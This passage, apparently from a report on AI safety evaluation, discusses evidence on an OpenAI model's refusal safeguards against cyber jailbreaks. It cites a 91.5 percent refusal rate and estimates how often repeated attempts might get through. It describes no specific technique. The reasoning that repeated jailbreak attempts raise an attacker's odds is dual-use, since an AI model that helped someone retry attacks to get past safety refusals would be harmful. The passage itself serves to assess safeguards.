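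Evidence about safeguards is also missing, because the British institute ran its December test with them switched off. The best available figure comes from the developer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would get through at least once about 59 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts for repeated abuse, so the true chance could be much lower. An outside evaluator could measure it by repeating the attacks with the safeguards on.
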